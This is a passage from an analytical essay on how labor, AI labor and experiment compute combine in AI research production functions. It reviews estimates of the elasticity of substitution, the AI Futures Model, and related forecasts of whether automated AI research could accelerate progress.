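- **Compute price:** the rental price per operation of the chips each company was probably using, such as A100s for OpenAI in 2022 and H100s in 2024.

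The regression includes a separate constant for each company, so the slope comes from changes within companies over time. The slope isn't affected if one company always uses more compute per employee than another. The estimate also relies on the assumption that AI systems did no research labor before 2025.

With raw compute, the estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Allowing for mistakes in the data as well raises the standard error to 0.66. Labor and compute would still be substitutes if σ were two of these larger errors below the estimate, at about 1.3.

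Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, defined as research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, because it would mean that laboratories use relatively less of an input when it gets cheaper. They treat the result as zero, which implies that researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions. The larger standard error, 0.42, is consistent with values up to about 0.7.

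In the running example, ten times the labor would multiply research input by 3.2 if σ is 2.58, and would not increase it at all if σ is zero.

### Why the same prices give opposite answers

This can happen, for example, if over a decade training compute and research compute both grow 10,000-fold, staff grows 20-fold, and the price of compute relative to wages falls by 90%.

With raw compute as the input, compute per researcher rises about 500-fold when the price of labor relative to compute rises tenfold. Since 10^2.7 is about 500, the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2.7.

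If the input is near-frontier experiments, their number stays constant, so experiments per researcher fall to a twentieth. Each experiment uses 10,000 times as much compute at a tenth of the price per unit, so it costs 1,000 times as much relative to researchers' pay. Since 1,000^0.43 is about 20, σ is 0.43.

In both cases, the laboratory's spending on compute rises 50-fold relative to its spending on labor. Compute's larger share of the budget is consistent with its being a substitute for labor when it is measured as raw compute, which got cheaper, and a complement when it is measured in experiments, which got more expensive. Whitfill and Wu explain their two results in the same way.

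### An estimate without data on experiments

To estimate σ for near-frontier experiments, Whitfill and Wu added training compute to the regression:

ln(K/L) = constant + σ·ln(w/p) + (1 − σ)·ln K_train

But their K is always a third of K_train. Substituting this into the equation removes research compute altogether:

ln L = constant − σ·ln(w/p) + σ·ln K_train

The estimate therefore depends only on headcount, prices and training compute, not on how many experiments any laboratory ran. Taken literally, the −0.10 means that, for a given amount of training compute, companies had slightly larger staffs when pay was high relative to the price of compute. Training compute appears on both sides of the original equation, which also helps explain why the regression accounts for 98% of the variation in compute per employee.

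The same problem undermines a test that seems to favor near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu argue that if raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed a great deal. Their training compute is research compute multiplied by three, so adding it would change the estimate even if raw compute were the right measure.

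The one-third ratio itself now looks badly wrong. Denain and Wu's estimates imply that R&D compute other than final training runs cost between 3.4 and 9.4 times as much as the final runs. If the error were the same every year, it would only change each company's constant. If the true ratio changed over time, σ would be wrong too. In the made-up decade, the effect would be:

| True change in the ratio of research to training compute | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
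|---|---|---|
| Falls to a tenth | 1.7 | 0.77 |
| None | 2.7 | 0.43 |
| Rises tenfold | 3.7 | 0.10 |

Denain and Wu cover only one period per company, so their figures don't show which row is closest to the truth. Davidson thinks near-frontier experiments have become scarcer, which would favor the top row, where labor and experiments are only mild complements.

### How stable the estimates are

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways. Standard errors are in parentheses.

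| Version | Observations | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 onward | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Adjusted compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local pay as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

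They describe the results as similar in every version, but the results differ when compute prices are adjusted to count better algorithms as a further fall in price.

But the 0.89 may be too low, because Whitfill and Wu mention adjusting only the price of compute. If better algorithms make each chip-hour worth more, they also raise the effective quantity of compute. Suppose software efficiency rises 1,000-fold in the made-up decade. Adjusting only the price then gives a σ of 0.67, while adjusting both price and quantity gives 1.4. If compute per researcher has grown by a larger factor than compute has become cheaper, adjusting both can't bring σ below 1.

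A deeper weakness is that most of the evidence comes from one trend shared by all the companies. Over the decade, compute got cheaper and the companies used more of it per person. The regressions have a constant for each company but none for each year, so anything else that pushed companies toward compute over the same years would affect the slope. Whitfill and Wu give the example of researchers becoming more productive, which could raise both their pay and the amount of compute they can use.

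To deal with this, they used an instrument, a variable that should affect the mix of inputs only through prices. They chose local pay for skilled workers, converted at exchange rates, because AI research methods are unlikely to change the general pay level in London or San Francisco. The estimates hardly changed. But local pay also tends to rise over time, so the instrument doesn't remove the shared trend. It is also slightly too weak for the near-frontier version, scoring 9.9 on a standard measure of strength where the usual minimum is 10.

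The pay data are another concern, because only 13 of the observations draw on company accounts. Even for these, pay is total staff cost divided by headcount, so if PitchBook's headcount is 10% too low, pay and compute per employee both come out 11% too high. Such errors push the estimated slope toward 1. Estimated pay is probably not the main problem, though, since using only the DeepMind data, which has the best pay figures, gives results close to the main ones.

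Finally, there are only four companies. Standard errors that rely on comparing so few groups are usually too small.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, called the 2025 findings inconclusive. No newer estimate based on AI companies' purchases seems to have replaced them. In October 2026, Tadepalli still cited the 2025 study for the possibility that experiment compute strongly complements labor.

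*Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* argues that even a reliable estimate of σ wouldn't be enough to tell whether AI progress will accelerate, because σ describes how inputs combine at one moment, and acceleration also depends on how much past discoveries improve later research. This is correct, but σ still matters in a model that includes this feedback, such as the Jones equation with a CES function for R.

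### Evidence from other research

Economists have data covering longer periods for research in general. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) covers the United States from 1968 to 2019. It measures research output by patent applications, labor by the hours of scientists, engineers and similar workers, and capital by accumulated R&D investment, depreciated at 15% a year. It fits a CES function together with an equation for how spending divides between capital and labor. The preferred estimates of σ are 0.79 and 0.76, so capital and labor are mild complements.

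These estimates depend on an assumption about how the productivity of each input changed, because quantities and prices alone can't separate those changes from σ, a result known as the Diamond–McFadden impossibility theorem. The made-up decade is also consistent with a σ of 0.7 if cheaper compute raised compute per researcher only fivefold and new methods that need more compute raised it another hundredfold.

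Growiec and colleagues had to assume a pattern for these productivity changes. In their preferred versions, the productivity of research labor grows steadily, by about 1.1% a year, while the productivity of research capital rises and falls in a long wave. Simpler patterns gave values of σ from 0.74 to 2.5, but the wave fits the data much better, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. Whitfill and Wu's main regression doesn't allow for such changes, so its σ of 2.58 could partly reflect research becoming more compute-intensive.

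There are two reasons not to apply 0.76 or 0.79 directly to AI. First, national accounts count all research spending as R&D investment, including researchers' pay, so the capital series covers much more than equipment. Second, capital grew 3.4% a year and labor 2.1%, so capital per researcher only about doubled in half a century. The data are therefore weak evidence about the effects of a tenfold or hundredfold change in that ratio.

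An earlier study of deep learning, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022), did not use prices. It covered 136 computer vision models published between 2012 and 2021, and measured each model's improvement over an accepted baseline, the computing power used, and the quality of the research team. Team quality was measured with a neural network trained to predict citations and journal rankings from the researchers' records.

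In their combined data, 1% more compute was associated with 0.15% to 0.18% faster progress, and 1% more human capital with 0.28% to 0.30%. Across all versions, compute's elasticity was between 29% and 44% of the sum of the two. To estimate σ, they added the squared log ratio of human capital to compute, a term whose coefficient is zero if the function is Cobb-Douglas. Their estimates of σ cluster tightly around 1.

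This approach has the advantage of not assuming that laboratories minimize costs. But Besiroglu and colleagues counted only the compute used for each published model, leaving out the failed experiments that led to it. Extra compute also makes a model more accurate without any new idea, so their compute elasticity partly measures the benefit of training a bigger model. Their formula for σ is an approximation that works best when σ is close to 1. Nearly all their data also predate today's large laboratories.

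### What managers' answers would reveal

Research managers could provide evidence that doesn't depend on past prices. Cunningham and colleagues propose surveying them about the effects of doubling the researchers, the compute, or both. The three answers together determine the weights, σ and the overall parallelization penalty.

Call the answers a, b and c, and suppose the speed of progress is R^λ. Doubling both inputs doubles R, so c = 2^λ. Writing u for ρ/λ, the CES function gives

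- a^u = γ + (1 − γ)·2^ρ
- b^u = γ·2^ρ + (1 − γ)
- c^u = 2^ρ

Adding the first two lines cancels γ:

a^u + b^u = 1 + c^u

The nonzero solution u of this equation gives ρ = u·log2(c) and γ = (b^u − 1)/(c^u − 1). If zero is the only solution, the function is Cobb-Douglas.

Suppose a manager answers 1.5 for twice the researchers, 1.2 for twice the compute and 2 for both. Then u is −1, because 1/1.5 + 1/1.2 and 1 + 1/2 both equal 1.5. Since log2(2) is 1, ρ is also −1, so σ is 0.5. The compute weight is (1/1.2 − 1)/(1/2 − 1), or one third.

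The next table keeps the answers of 1.5 and 1.2 and changes only the answer for doubling both:

| Answer for doubling both | σ | Compute weight γ | Speedup from ten times the labor | Speedup from unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 4.3 | 0.29 | 4.4 times | no limit |
| 1.8 | 1 | 0.31 | 3.8 times | no limit |
| 1.9 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 3.0 times | 6.5 times |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 2.5 times | 3 times |

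The weight hardly changes, so a survey could measure it fairly well. σ is much harder to measure. The difference between 1.8 and 2.0 is enough to separate Cobb-Douglas from strong complementarity, and few managers could judge their own progress that precisely. Averaging many answers would reduce random errors but not mistakes that managers share.

Questions about tenfold changes would separate the cases better. In the top and bottom rows, managers give the same answer for doubling the staff, but they would answer 4.4 and 2.5, respectively, for ten times the staff. But no manager has experience of such a change.

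The calculation also assumes that any crowding penalty applies to the whole of R. If it applies only to labor, the same three answers still determine σ, the weights and the penalty, but the weights can differ. For example, if the answer for doubling both labor and compute is 1.8, the compute weight is 0.26 instead of 0.31.

### Randomized budgets and AI labor

An experiment could replace the managers' guesses with measurements. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labor and compute, and Whitfill and Wu also plan randomized trials. With random assignment, neither pay trends nor new research methods can explain the differences between groups.

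The simplest design has four groups of teams: ordinary teams, teams with twice the staff, teams with twice the compute, and teams with both. If the last three groups progress a, b and c times as fast as ordinary teams, the gap between ln c and ln a + ln b is evidence about σ. The gap is zero under Cobb-Douglas and 0.105 in the example where σ is 0.5. Suppose chance alone often makes a team's progress 1.6 times faster or slower than average, a standard deviation of about 0.5 in log terms. Each group would then need about 360 teams for a gap of 0.105 to be twice its standard error, far more than any laboratory could spare.

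Tenfold changes make the gap about ten times as large, so four teams per group could be enough. A laboratory could give a few teams ten times the compute, but it can't easily give them ten times the people, and a team that suddenly grew that much would need months to reorganize.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest AI labor as a cheaper substitute for human labor because it makes large changes in the amount of labor practical. An experimenter can run ten times as many agents, or let each one reason for longer, and repeat the test many times on the same problem.

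*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes close to this design. It gave AI models eight research problems, each with up to 40 hours on a single H100. The model being tested chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. The coding agent was the same in every run. At least two human experts worked on each problem under the same limits. A model's score is the compute the best expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the compute the model needed to reach it.

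Anthropic's Opus 5.0 scored 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium effort and 1.29 at maximum effort, so it needed less than half as much experiment compute at maximum effort as at low effort. Making it keep reasoning between experiments improved its efficiency by a further factor of 1.38, although the uncertainty interval, 0.86 to 2.18, is consistent with no improvement. In some runs with this extra reasoning, the model predicted results and set criteria for stopping an experiment early.

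These results show that AI labor can replace some compute, but they don't provide an estimate of σ. That would also require measuring how much the compute savings shrink with each further increase in reasoning. Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the scores as if the runs had ended after 5 to 40 hours, and the leading models' scores hardly changed from 10 hours on. This doesn't identify σ, because shorter runs contain less reasoning as well as less compute. The mix of the two stays roughly the same, so we would expect steady scores at any σ. To estimate σ, an experimenter would have to vary reasoning and compute separately.

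A related design would randomize prices. In *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for AI research agents, each agent decides how much of a total budget to spend on generating data, training models and evaluating them. Experimenters can change the budget while keeping the problem the same. If they also charged agents for their own reasoning and varied the price of training at random, they could run the price regression without a shared time trend. The result would still depend on how well the agents manage their budgets.

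The choice of problems may matter as much as the design. Jaffe and Sherburn's problems have clear scores that take only minutes to calculate, and each experiment fits on one chip. When they hid the scoring method for four problems, Opus 5.0's score on them fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although the difference isn't statistically significant with so few problems. If the drop is real, AI labor saves less compute when researchers have to work out for themselves whether they are making progress, as they often do in frontier research.

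## Aggregates in which AI systems supply the labor

Laboratories have so far mostly bought labor and compute separately, by paying researchers and renting chips. AI systems that do research also run on chips, and the chip-hours they use are unavailable for experiments. A laboratory that relies on AI labor therefore has to divide its chips between the two uses. A forecaster also has to decide how AI labor combines with human labor.

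### People plus copies

The simplest approach adds AI researchers to the human staff:

L = H + A·K_inf/c

H is the number of people, and K_inf is the number of chip-hours a year used to run AI researchers. c is the number of chip-hours a year that one AI researcher needs, with today's software, to do as much as a person. A is software efficiency relative to today.

Suppose the running example's laboratory has 100 people and 100 million chip-hours a year at $2 each, and that running one AI researcher for a year takes c = 100,000 chip-hours, or $200,000. If the laboratory moves a tenth of its chip-hours from experiments to AI labor, it gains 100 AI researchers. Labor doubles, experiment compute falls by 10%, and research input R rises by 17% under Cobb-Douglas.

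The formula uses the same A for running models as for training them, although some improvements, like multi-query attention, help only with running them. It also assumes that more workers can make up for lower quality. Tadepalli objects that this kind of labor measure implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

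### The best split of a fixed chip stock

Suppose that AI does all the research labor and the laboratory has a fixed total of K_tot chip-hours. If a fraction x runs AI researchers and the rest runs experiments, then

R = [(1 − x)·K_tot]^γ · [A·x·K_tot/c]^(1−γ)

Taking logs separates the terms that contain x:

ln R = γ·ln(1 − x) + (1 − γ)·ln x + terms without x

At the best split, a small change in x makes no difference, so the derivative is zero:

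(1 − γ)/x = γ/(1 − x), which gives x = 1 − γ

The best split gives AI researchers a share of the chips equal to the labor weight, which is one third in the running example. This share does not depend on A or c, so it stays the same however efficient the software becomes. This is the cost-share result with chips in place of dollars. If a laboratory had fully automated its research and chosen the best split, one could infer γ from its chip allocation.

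The split of chips between AI researchers and experiments doesn't have to be exact. Research input is less than 6% below its maximum when AI researchers get anywhere from 20% to 50% of the chips, but about 60% below it when they get only 1%.

While people still do part of the work, AI researchers should get less. Let h be the fraction of the chips that it would take to replace the human staff, or H·c/(A·K_tot). The same calculation then gives

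x = (1 − γ) − γ·h

In the example, replacing 100 people would take 10 million chip-hours, so h is 0.1 and x is 0.27. The laboratory runs 267 AI researchers alongside its 100 people, and R is 25% higher than it would be without the AI researchers. As A rises, h shrinks and x approaches one third.

The formula also implies that AI labor is worth buying (x is above zero) only if h is below (1 − γ)/γ, or 0.5. At h = 0.5, an AI researcher uses 500,000 chip-hours a year, which cost $1 million, as much as a human researcher costs.

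If labor and experiments are complements, the best split depends on A, because experiments become the scarce input as AI labor needs less compute. In a CES function with ρ = −0.4 that is normalized at the laboratory's original staff and chips and leaves out human labor, AI researchers should get 24% of the chips when the whole stock could run ten times the original staff, and 8% when it could run a thousand times the original staff. A falling share of chips for AI labor would therefore be evidence of complementarity, but only after AI has taken over the labor. Until then, the share should rise at almost any σ as AI becomes efficient enough to use, so the recent jump in OpenAI's coding inference is weak evidence about σ.

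### Two elasticities in one model

A nested aggregate combines inputs in two stages. An inner function combines the research tasks done by people and those done by AI into labor, and an outer function combines that labor with experiment compute. Unlike adding people and AI researchers together, this method does not assume that AI can do every part of the job.

Each function has its own elasticity of substitution, σ. The inner function's elasticity measures how far extra work on one task, such as writing code, can make up for too little work on another, such as checking results. The outer function's elasticity measures how far labor can make up for a lack of experiments. The AI Futures Model uses a σ of 0.33 for the inner function (ρ = −2) and 0.87 for the outer one (ρ = −0.155), so swapping the two values would be a serious mistake.

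For example, suppose AI supplies unlimited labor on half of all tasks and people move to the other half. The most that total labor can rise is

(1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ))

where f is the fraction of tasks that AI does. With a σ of 0.33 this gives 2.8 times, but with the outer function's 0.87 it gives 175 times.

### The AI Futures Model step by step

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) is the most detailed of these nested models. It calculates research input as follows.

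1. **Automation.** The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) grows on a log scale. AI also keeps getting more efficient at the tasks it can already do.
2. **Labor on each task.** Human labor and AI labor simply add up, as in the formula for people plus copies. The model spreads both across tasks in the best way.
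3. **Total coding labor, L.** A CES function with ρ = −2 combines the tasks, so a shortage of work on any important task holds back the total.
4. **Diminishing returns.** Coding labor gets an exponent λ of about 0.5, so four times the labor counts as twice as much. Experiment compute K gets an exponent ζ of 0.65, so ten times the compute counts as 4.5 times as much.
5. **Experiment throughput, X.** A second CES function, with ρ = −0.155, combines the two.
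6. **Research taste, T.** This is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. It multiplies the result.

With inputs measured relative to today's, the last three steps are

X = [γ·K^(ζρ) + (1 − γ)·L^(λρ)]^(1/ρ)

R = T·X

R then enters the Jones equation with an exponent of 1, because the model has already applied its penalties to the separate inputs.

The model assigns fixed percentages of its chips to training, experiments and automated coders instead of using the best split. One of the developers explained that they expected the split to matter less than other things, and that it was unclear what the best split should mean. For example, a laboratory that only wanted the best possible model at the end of the year would spend all its chips on experiments and then, at some point, switch them all to training. The developer suggested checking how many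 chips of experiment compute would make up for losing one chip of AI labor. At the best split the answer is one, and the developer doubted that the model would pass this check.

### How taste escapes the ceiling

With experiment compute fixed at today's level and coding labor unlimited, X can't rise above γ^(1/ρ). Values that fit the model's settings put this ceiling at about 15. But research input is T·X, so it can reach 15·T, and nothing in the formula ties T to the number of chips available for experiments. If taste were part of labor instead, it would sit inside the CES function and the ceiling would apply to it too:

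| Change, with experiment compute fixed | R, taste outside | R, taste inside labor |
|---|---|---|
| Taste up 10 times, today's coding labor | 10 times | 2.0 times |
| Taste up 10 times, unlimited coding labor | 150 times | 15 times |
| Taste up 100 times, unlimited coding labor | 1,500 times | 15 times |

Placing taste outside the function implies that a tenfold improvement in choosing experiments is worth as much as running ten times as many, however few chips there are. This is a strong assumption, and the model's fastest forecasts depend heavily on it. AI Futures Project expects further coding automation to matter less as experiment compute runs short, and improving taste to drive most of any software-only explosion.

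Suppose taste doubles m times whenever effective compute doubles. With fixed chips and constant X, R is proportional to A^m, and the Jones equation gives a growth rate proportional to A^(m−β). Progress accelerates if m is above β, that is, if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The developers call this a taste-only singularity, and under one developer's parameters, it had a 38% chance of happening.

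There is some support for putting taste outside the aggregate. A researcher who can predict which experiments will fail saves the compute they would have used, and models needed less compute on the TasteVal problems when they reasoned more. The argument against this is that taste comes from seeing the results of experiments. A commenter on the model compared taste to a stock that depreciates as research moves into unfamiliar areas. If so, a laboratory that can't run enough experiments would eventually run short of taste too, and some of the ceiling would return.

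The scale of taste is also uncertain. The December version gives a median researcher a taste of 1 and someone at the 99.9th percentile 3.7, roughly a factor of 1.5 per standard deviation. It extends this factor to AI far above the human range, so an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have about 50 times the median researcher's taste. One reviewer saw no way of knowing whether that was right. The model's limits on taste are separate from the supply of compute.

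The company's taste is the average of its researchers' taste, with AI replacing every person it surpasses. The reviewer thought this undervalues the very best people, who set the direction for everyone else. One of the developers replied that they had meant to try an alternative to the average but ran out of time.

### Turning answers into parameters

Nobody can observe γ, ρ or ζ, so the developers inferred them from estimates of what would happen to research if its inputs changed drastically. With λ given, three answers are enough. The following ones are illustrative, but they reproduce the model's settings:

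- **Unlimited coding labor, same compute:** research goes 15 times faster. The labor term vanishes, so γ^(1/ρ) = 15, or γ = 15^ρ.
- **Unlimited compute, same coding labor:** research goes 1,000 times faster. The compute term vanishes, so 1 − γ = 1000^ρ.
- **Ten times less compute, same coding labor:** research goes 2.8 times slower.

Adding the first two equations removes γ and leaves 15^ρ + 1000^ρ = 1. The solution is ρ = −0.155, which makes γ 0.66. The answer about ten times less compute then gives ζ = 0.65. If that answer were 2 instead of 2.8, ζ would be 0.45, and if it were 4, ζ would be 0.87.

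For small changes, the elasticity of X is γ·ζ = 0.43 with respect to compute and (1 − γ)·λ = 0.17 with respect to coding labor. Labor's share of the sum is 29%, within the 12% to 35% range METR used in its simpler February 2026 model. The comparison is loose because METR includes in labor the skill that is called taste in the AI Futures Model.

The developers' 90% interval for the answer about unlimited coding labor is very wide, from 2.0 to 201 times. The next table keeps the answer for unlimited compute at 1,000 and applies each value for unlimited coding labor to a 32-fold rise in coding labor.

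| Speedup from unlimited coding labor | γ | ρ | Rise in X from 32 times the coding labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 times | 0.83 | −0.26 | 1.3 times |
| 15 times | 0.66 | −0.155 | 1.7 times |
| 201 times | 0.55 | −0.11 | 2.1 times |

Although the ceiling varies by a factor of 100, the result for 32 times the labor varies only from 1.3 to 2.1. This is partly because the exponent λ reduces 32 times the labor to 5.7 times before compute has any effect.

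That exponent applies to human researchers, who duplicate work and spend time in meetings. Copies of one AI might coordinate better, and one of the developers agreed that AI labor should ideally have its own penalty. With a λ of 0.8, the value in the middle row would rise from 1.7 to 2.3. The reviewer raised a similar doubt about the answers, which concern human researchers with unusual resources. Superhuman researchers might find ways to run each experiment with less compute.

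AI Futures Project acknowledges that the model also leaves out the shift toward less compute-heavy research that Davidson expects. Eli Lifland, one of the developers, gave this omission as one reason he expected faster progress than the model predicted.

### What changed in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made only small changes to these parts of the model, including a new estimate of current coding uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies coding labor. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), a larger revision published in August, sets the coding part of the model differently but lists no change to the function that combines labor with compute.

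That part of the model has three adjustable settings: today's coding uplift, the spread in difficulty of coding tasks, and the level of AI capability at which AI alone can do them all. The developers previously inferred that level from the length of the tasks AI can complete. In the version they now prefer, they estimate how fast uplift is growing and use the model to calculate the level. In the median case, coding uplift is a factor of 32 at the point when the laboratory would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. Lifland and colleagues think the true figure is a little lower, because AI may do some coding tasks less efficiently than people.

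They also began to simulate training runs, so a new algorithm doesn't improve the AI researchers until the laboratory has trained a model with it. This delay between better software and better taste made very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland also raised the taste multiple of top researchers from 3.7 to 4 and assumed slightly faster growth in AI taste, which had the opposite effect.

Later estimates of AI's effect on progress were much higher than the model had predicted. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI alone had multiplied the rate of progress by 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given an effect that large less than a 4% chance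 of occurring by November.

With the settings above, coding labor alone would have to rise about 29-fold to make research 1.7 times faster, which is nearly the level at which AI replaces the programmers. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of fourfold. Four times the coding labor would make research only 26% faster, so research taste would have to supply a further factor of 1.35 to reach 1.7.

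For their new forecast, Lifland and colleagues kept the old function and parameter ranges, and used only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure. In the median one, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That could explain the figure, but the match would look equally good if λ were too low for AI labor, or if AI had caused less of the acceleration than METR guessed. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that growth in experiment compute probably drove part of the acceleration.

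### Tadepalli's aggregate without experiments

Tadepalli's own model, published a month earlier, leaves out experiment compute. All of its compute runs AI researchers, so there is no need to choose how to split compute between researchers and experiments, and a shortage of experiments cannot cap research. Its R corresponds to the inner function of a nested model, the one that combines tasks into labor.

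Let f be the fraction of tasks that AI can do and N the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, measured in human equivalents. With σ for substitution between tasks, the most research that the laboratory can get is

R = [f^(1/σ)·N^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − f)^(1/σ)·H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)) when f is below N/(H + N)

R = H + N when f is above it

The simple sum of people and AI researchers is correct once AI can do a large enough share of the tasks. With 100 people and 900 AI researchers, that share is 90%. Automating more tasks beyond that adds nothing, because the AI labor is already spread so thinly that people do some of the automated tasks too.

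If AI can do less than 90% of the tasks, the tasks that only people can do limit how much the rest can add to research input. At Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, research input is 9.2 times the human-only level if AI can do 80% of the tasks, but only 4.2 times if it can do half. If AI can do half, even an unlimited number of AI researchers would raise research input to only 5.9 times the human-only level.

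For progress to keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips, AI has to both run on less compute and become able to do more tasks. Tadepalli calculates a return for each improvement, and both returns have to be above 1. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and both returns exceed 1 in 49% of the simulations.

Adding experiments would greatly lower the returns. If Tadepalli's R is the labor in the running example's Cobb-Douglas index and experiment compute is fixed, including the past growth of experiment compute lowers the returns to 0.80 and 2.58. Labor's weight of one third lowers them further, to 0.27 and 0.86, and both conditions fail. (The returns fall by less if better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs.) The 49% therefore doesn't include the possibility that a shortage of experiment compute prevents an explosion.

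### People, AI workers and experiments together

Cunningham and colleagues include all three inputs in their aggregate but don't choose a function for it, because they think nobody yet understands the differences between human and AI researchers well enough to specify one.

The models differ mainly in what they include and in how better AI raises research input:

| Aggregate | Experiment compute | What better AI changes |
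|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model | Combined with coding labor | Tasks that AI can do, its efficiency on them, and taste |
| Tadepalli | Left out | Tasks that AI can do and its efficiency on them |
| Cunningham and colleagues | One of three inputs | The quality of each AI worker |

In their version, the effective number of AI researchers is

N = C^q·K_inf

C is AI capability, and q measures how much a gain in capability is worth compared with running more copies. If q is 0.3, a doubling of C is worth 23% more copies. By the chain rule, the elasticity of R with respect to C is the elasticity with respect to N multiplied by q. Since a laboratory buys N by paying for inference, its elasticity is inference's share of research spending, S_inf:

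elasticity of R with respect to C = q·S_inf

They define C so that a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index multiplies it by e, about 2.7. Earlier research on trading training compute for inference compute then implies a q of 0.15 to 0.3. Their threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is a 15% rise in research input per point on the index. To reach that threshold, AI labor would have to account for half of research spending if q is 0.3, and all of it if q is 0.15.

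That condition is hard to meet. In the running example, AI labor's weight could never exceed the one third assigned to all labor, even if AI replaced everyone. The response would be at most 10% per point, so with these weights the laboratory would stay below the threshold however good its AI became. To exceed it, the laboratory would need a labor weight above one half, a higher q than the old estimates suggest, or a lower threshold.

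The spending formula also conflicts with their other estimate, of about 9% per point, which spreads a fourfold uplift that Anthropic's engineers reported over a 16-point gain on the index. The formula gives at most 2.4% per point if AI labor takes 8% of the budget, as OpenAI's agent use would in the running example.

Most of the gap comes from treating an uplift in labor as an equal uplift in research. If labor has a weight of one third, quadrupling it multiplies research input by 1.59, or 2.9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI's effect on research is smaller than its effect on people's own tasks, and they think the fourfold figure is too high, so their 9% is closer to an upper bound than to a central estimate. The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which AI was becoming more useful, so the latest points may have been worth more than the early ones.

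## How far automating labor alone raises research input

As long as experiments matter, increasing labor alone raises research input by a smaller factor than the increase in labor. How much smaller depends on the aggregate used. The table compares the aggregates for the same large increase in labor, with experiment compute fixed and both inputs starting at today's level.

| Aggregate | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
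|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ = 2), labor weight 1/3 | 3.0 times | 16 times | no limit |
| Cobb-Douglas, labor weight 0.55 | 3.5 times | 12.6 times | no limit |
| Cobb-Douglas, equal weights | 3.2 times | 10 times | no limit |
| Cobb-Douglas, labor weight 1/3 | 2.2 times | 4.6 times | no limit |
| CES, equal weights, ρ = −0.2 | 2.8 times | 6.0 times | 32 times |
| CES, equal weights, ρ = −0.4 | 2.4 times | 3.9 times | 5.7 times |
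| Fixed proportions | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the first tenfold rise, the weights matter most. Under Cobb-Douglas, lowering labor's weight from 0.55 to a third cuts the result from 3.5 to 2.2, while lowering ρ from 0 to −0.4 at equal weights cuts it only from 3.2 to 2.4. The two changes matter about equally at 150 times the labor. At 1,000 times, the change in weights cuts the result from 45 to 10, and the change in ρ cuts it from 32 to 4.9. (Fixed proportions are an exception, because extra labor is useless from the start.)

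Estimating how much coding agents speed up research this year therefore mostly requires the weights, but forecasting the period after full automation requires σ, which is much harder to estimate.

### From lines of code to R&D speed

Anthropic has published a number that lets outsiders try the calculation on a real company. According to Anthropic, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa turned this into an estimate of researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises the output of research labor, and then into an R&D speedup:

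1. **Code to labor.** Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI doesn't help with the other half. If code and other work combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, the uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83.
2. **Labor to R&D.** With Greenblatt's labor weight of 0.55 and compute fixed, the speedup is 2.83^0.55, or 1.77.

Kwa is quite unsure that coding took half of researchers' time. If it took 30%, the uplift is 1.9 and the speedup is 1.4. If it took 70%, the uplift is 4.3 and the speedup is 2.2.

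The first step depends little on how well coding substitutes for other research work. If the two are complements, researchers spend less of their time coding once it gets faster, so getting eight times the code requires a very large increase in output per hour of coding. If they are substitutes, researchers spend more of their time coding, and a smaller increase per hour is enough.

| σ between coding and other work | Code per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding now | Researcher uplift |
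|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

This method works well now partly by luck, because Kwa shows that the effect of σ nearly cancels when code output has risen by a factor of about e², or 7.4. The method will work less well as code output rises further. If code output rises 30-fold, the uplift is 5.5 with σ at 1 but only 3.5 with σ at 0.5.

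The bigger doubt is whether eight times the code is worth eight times as much. Anthropic calls the figure almost certainly an overstatement of the productivity gain, and Kwa lists several possible reasons:

- **Verbosity.** In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 leaves 4.4 times the code. If AI also helps less with high-stakes code, the uplift is 1.8 to 2.1, and research goes 40% to 50% faster.
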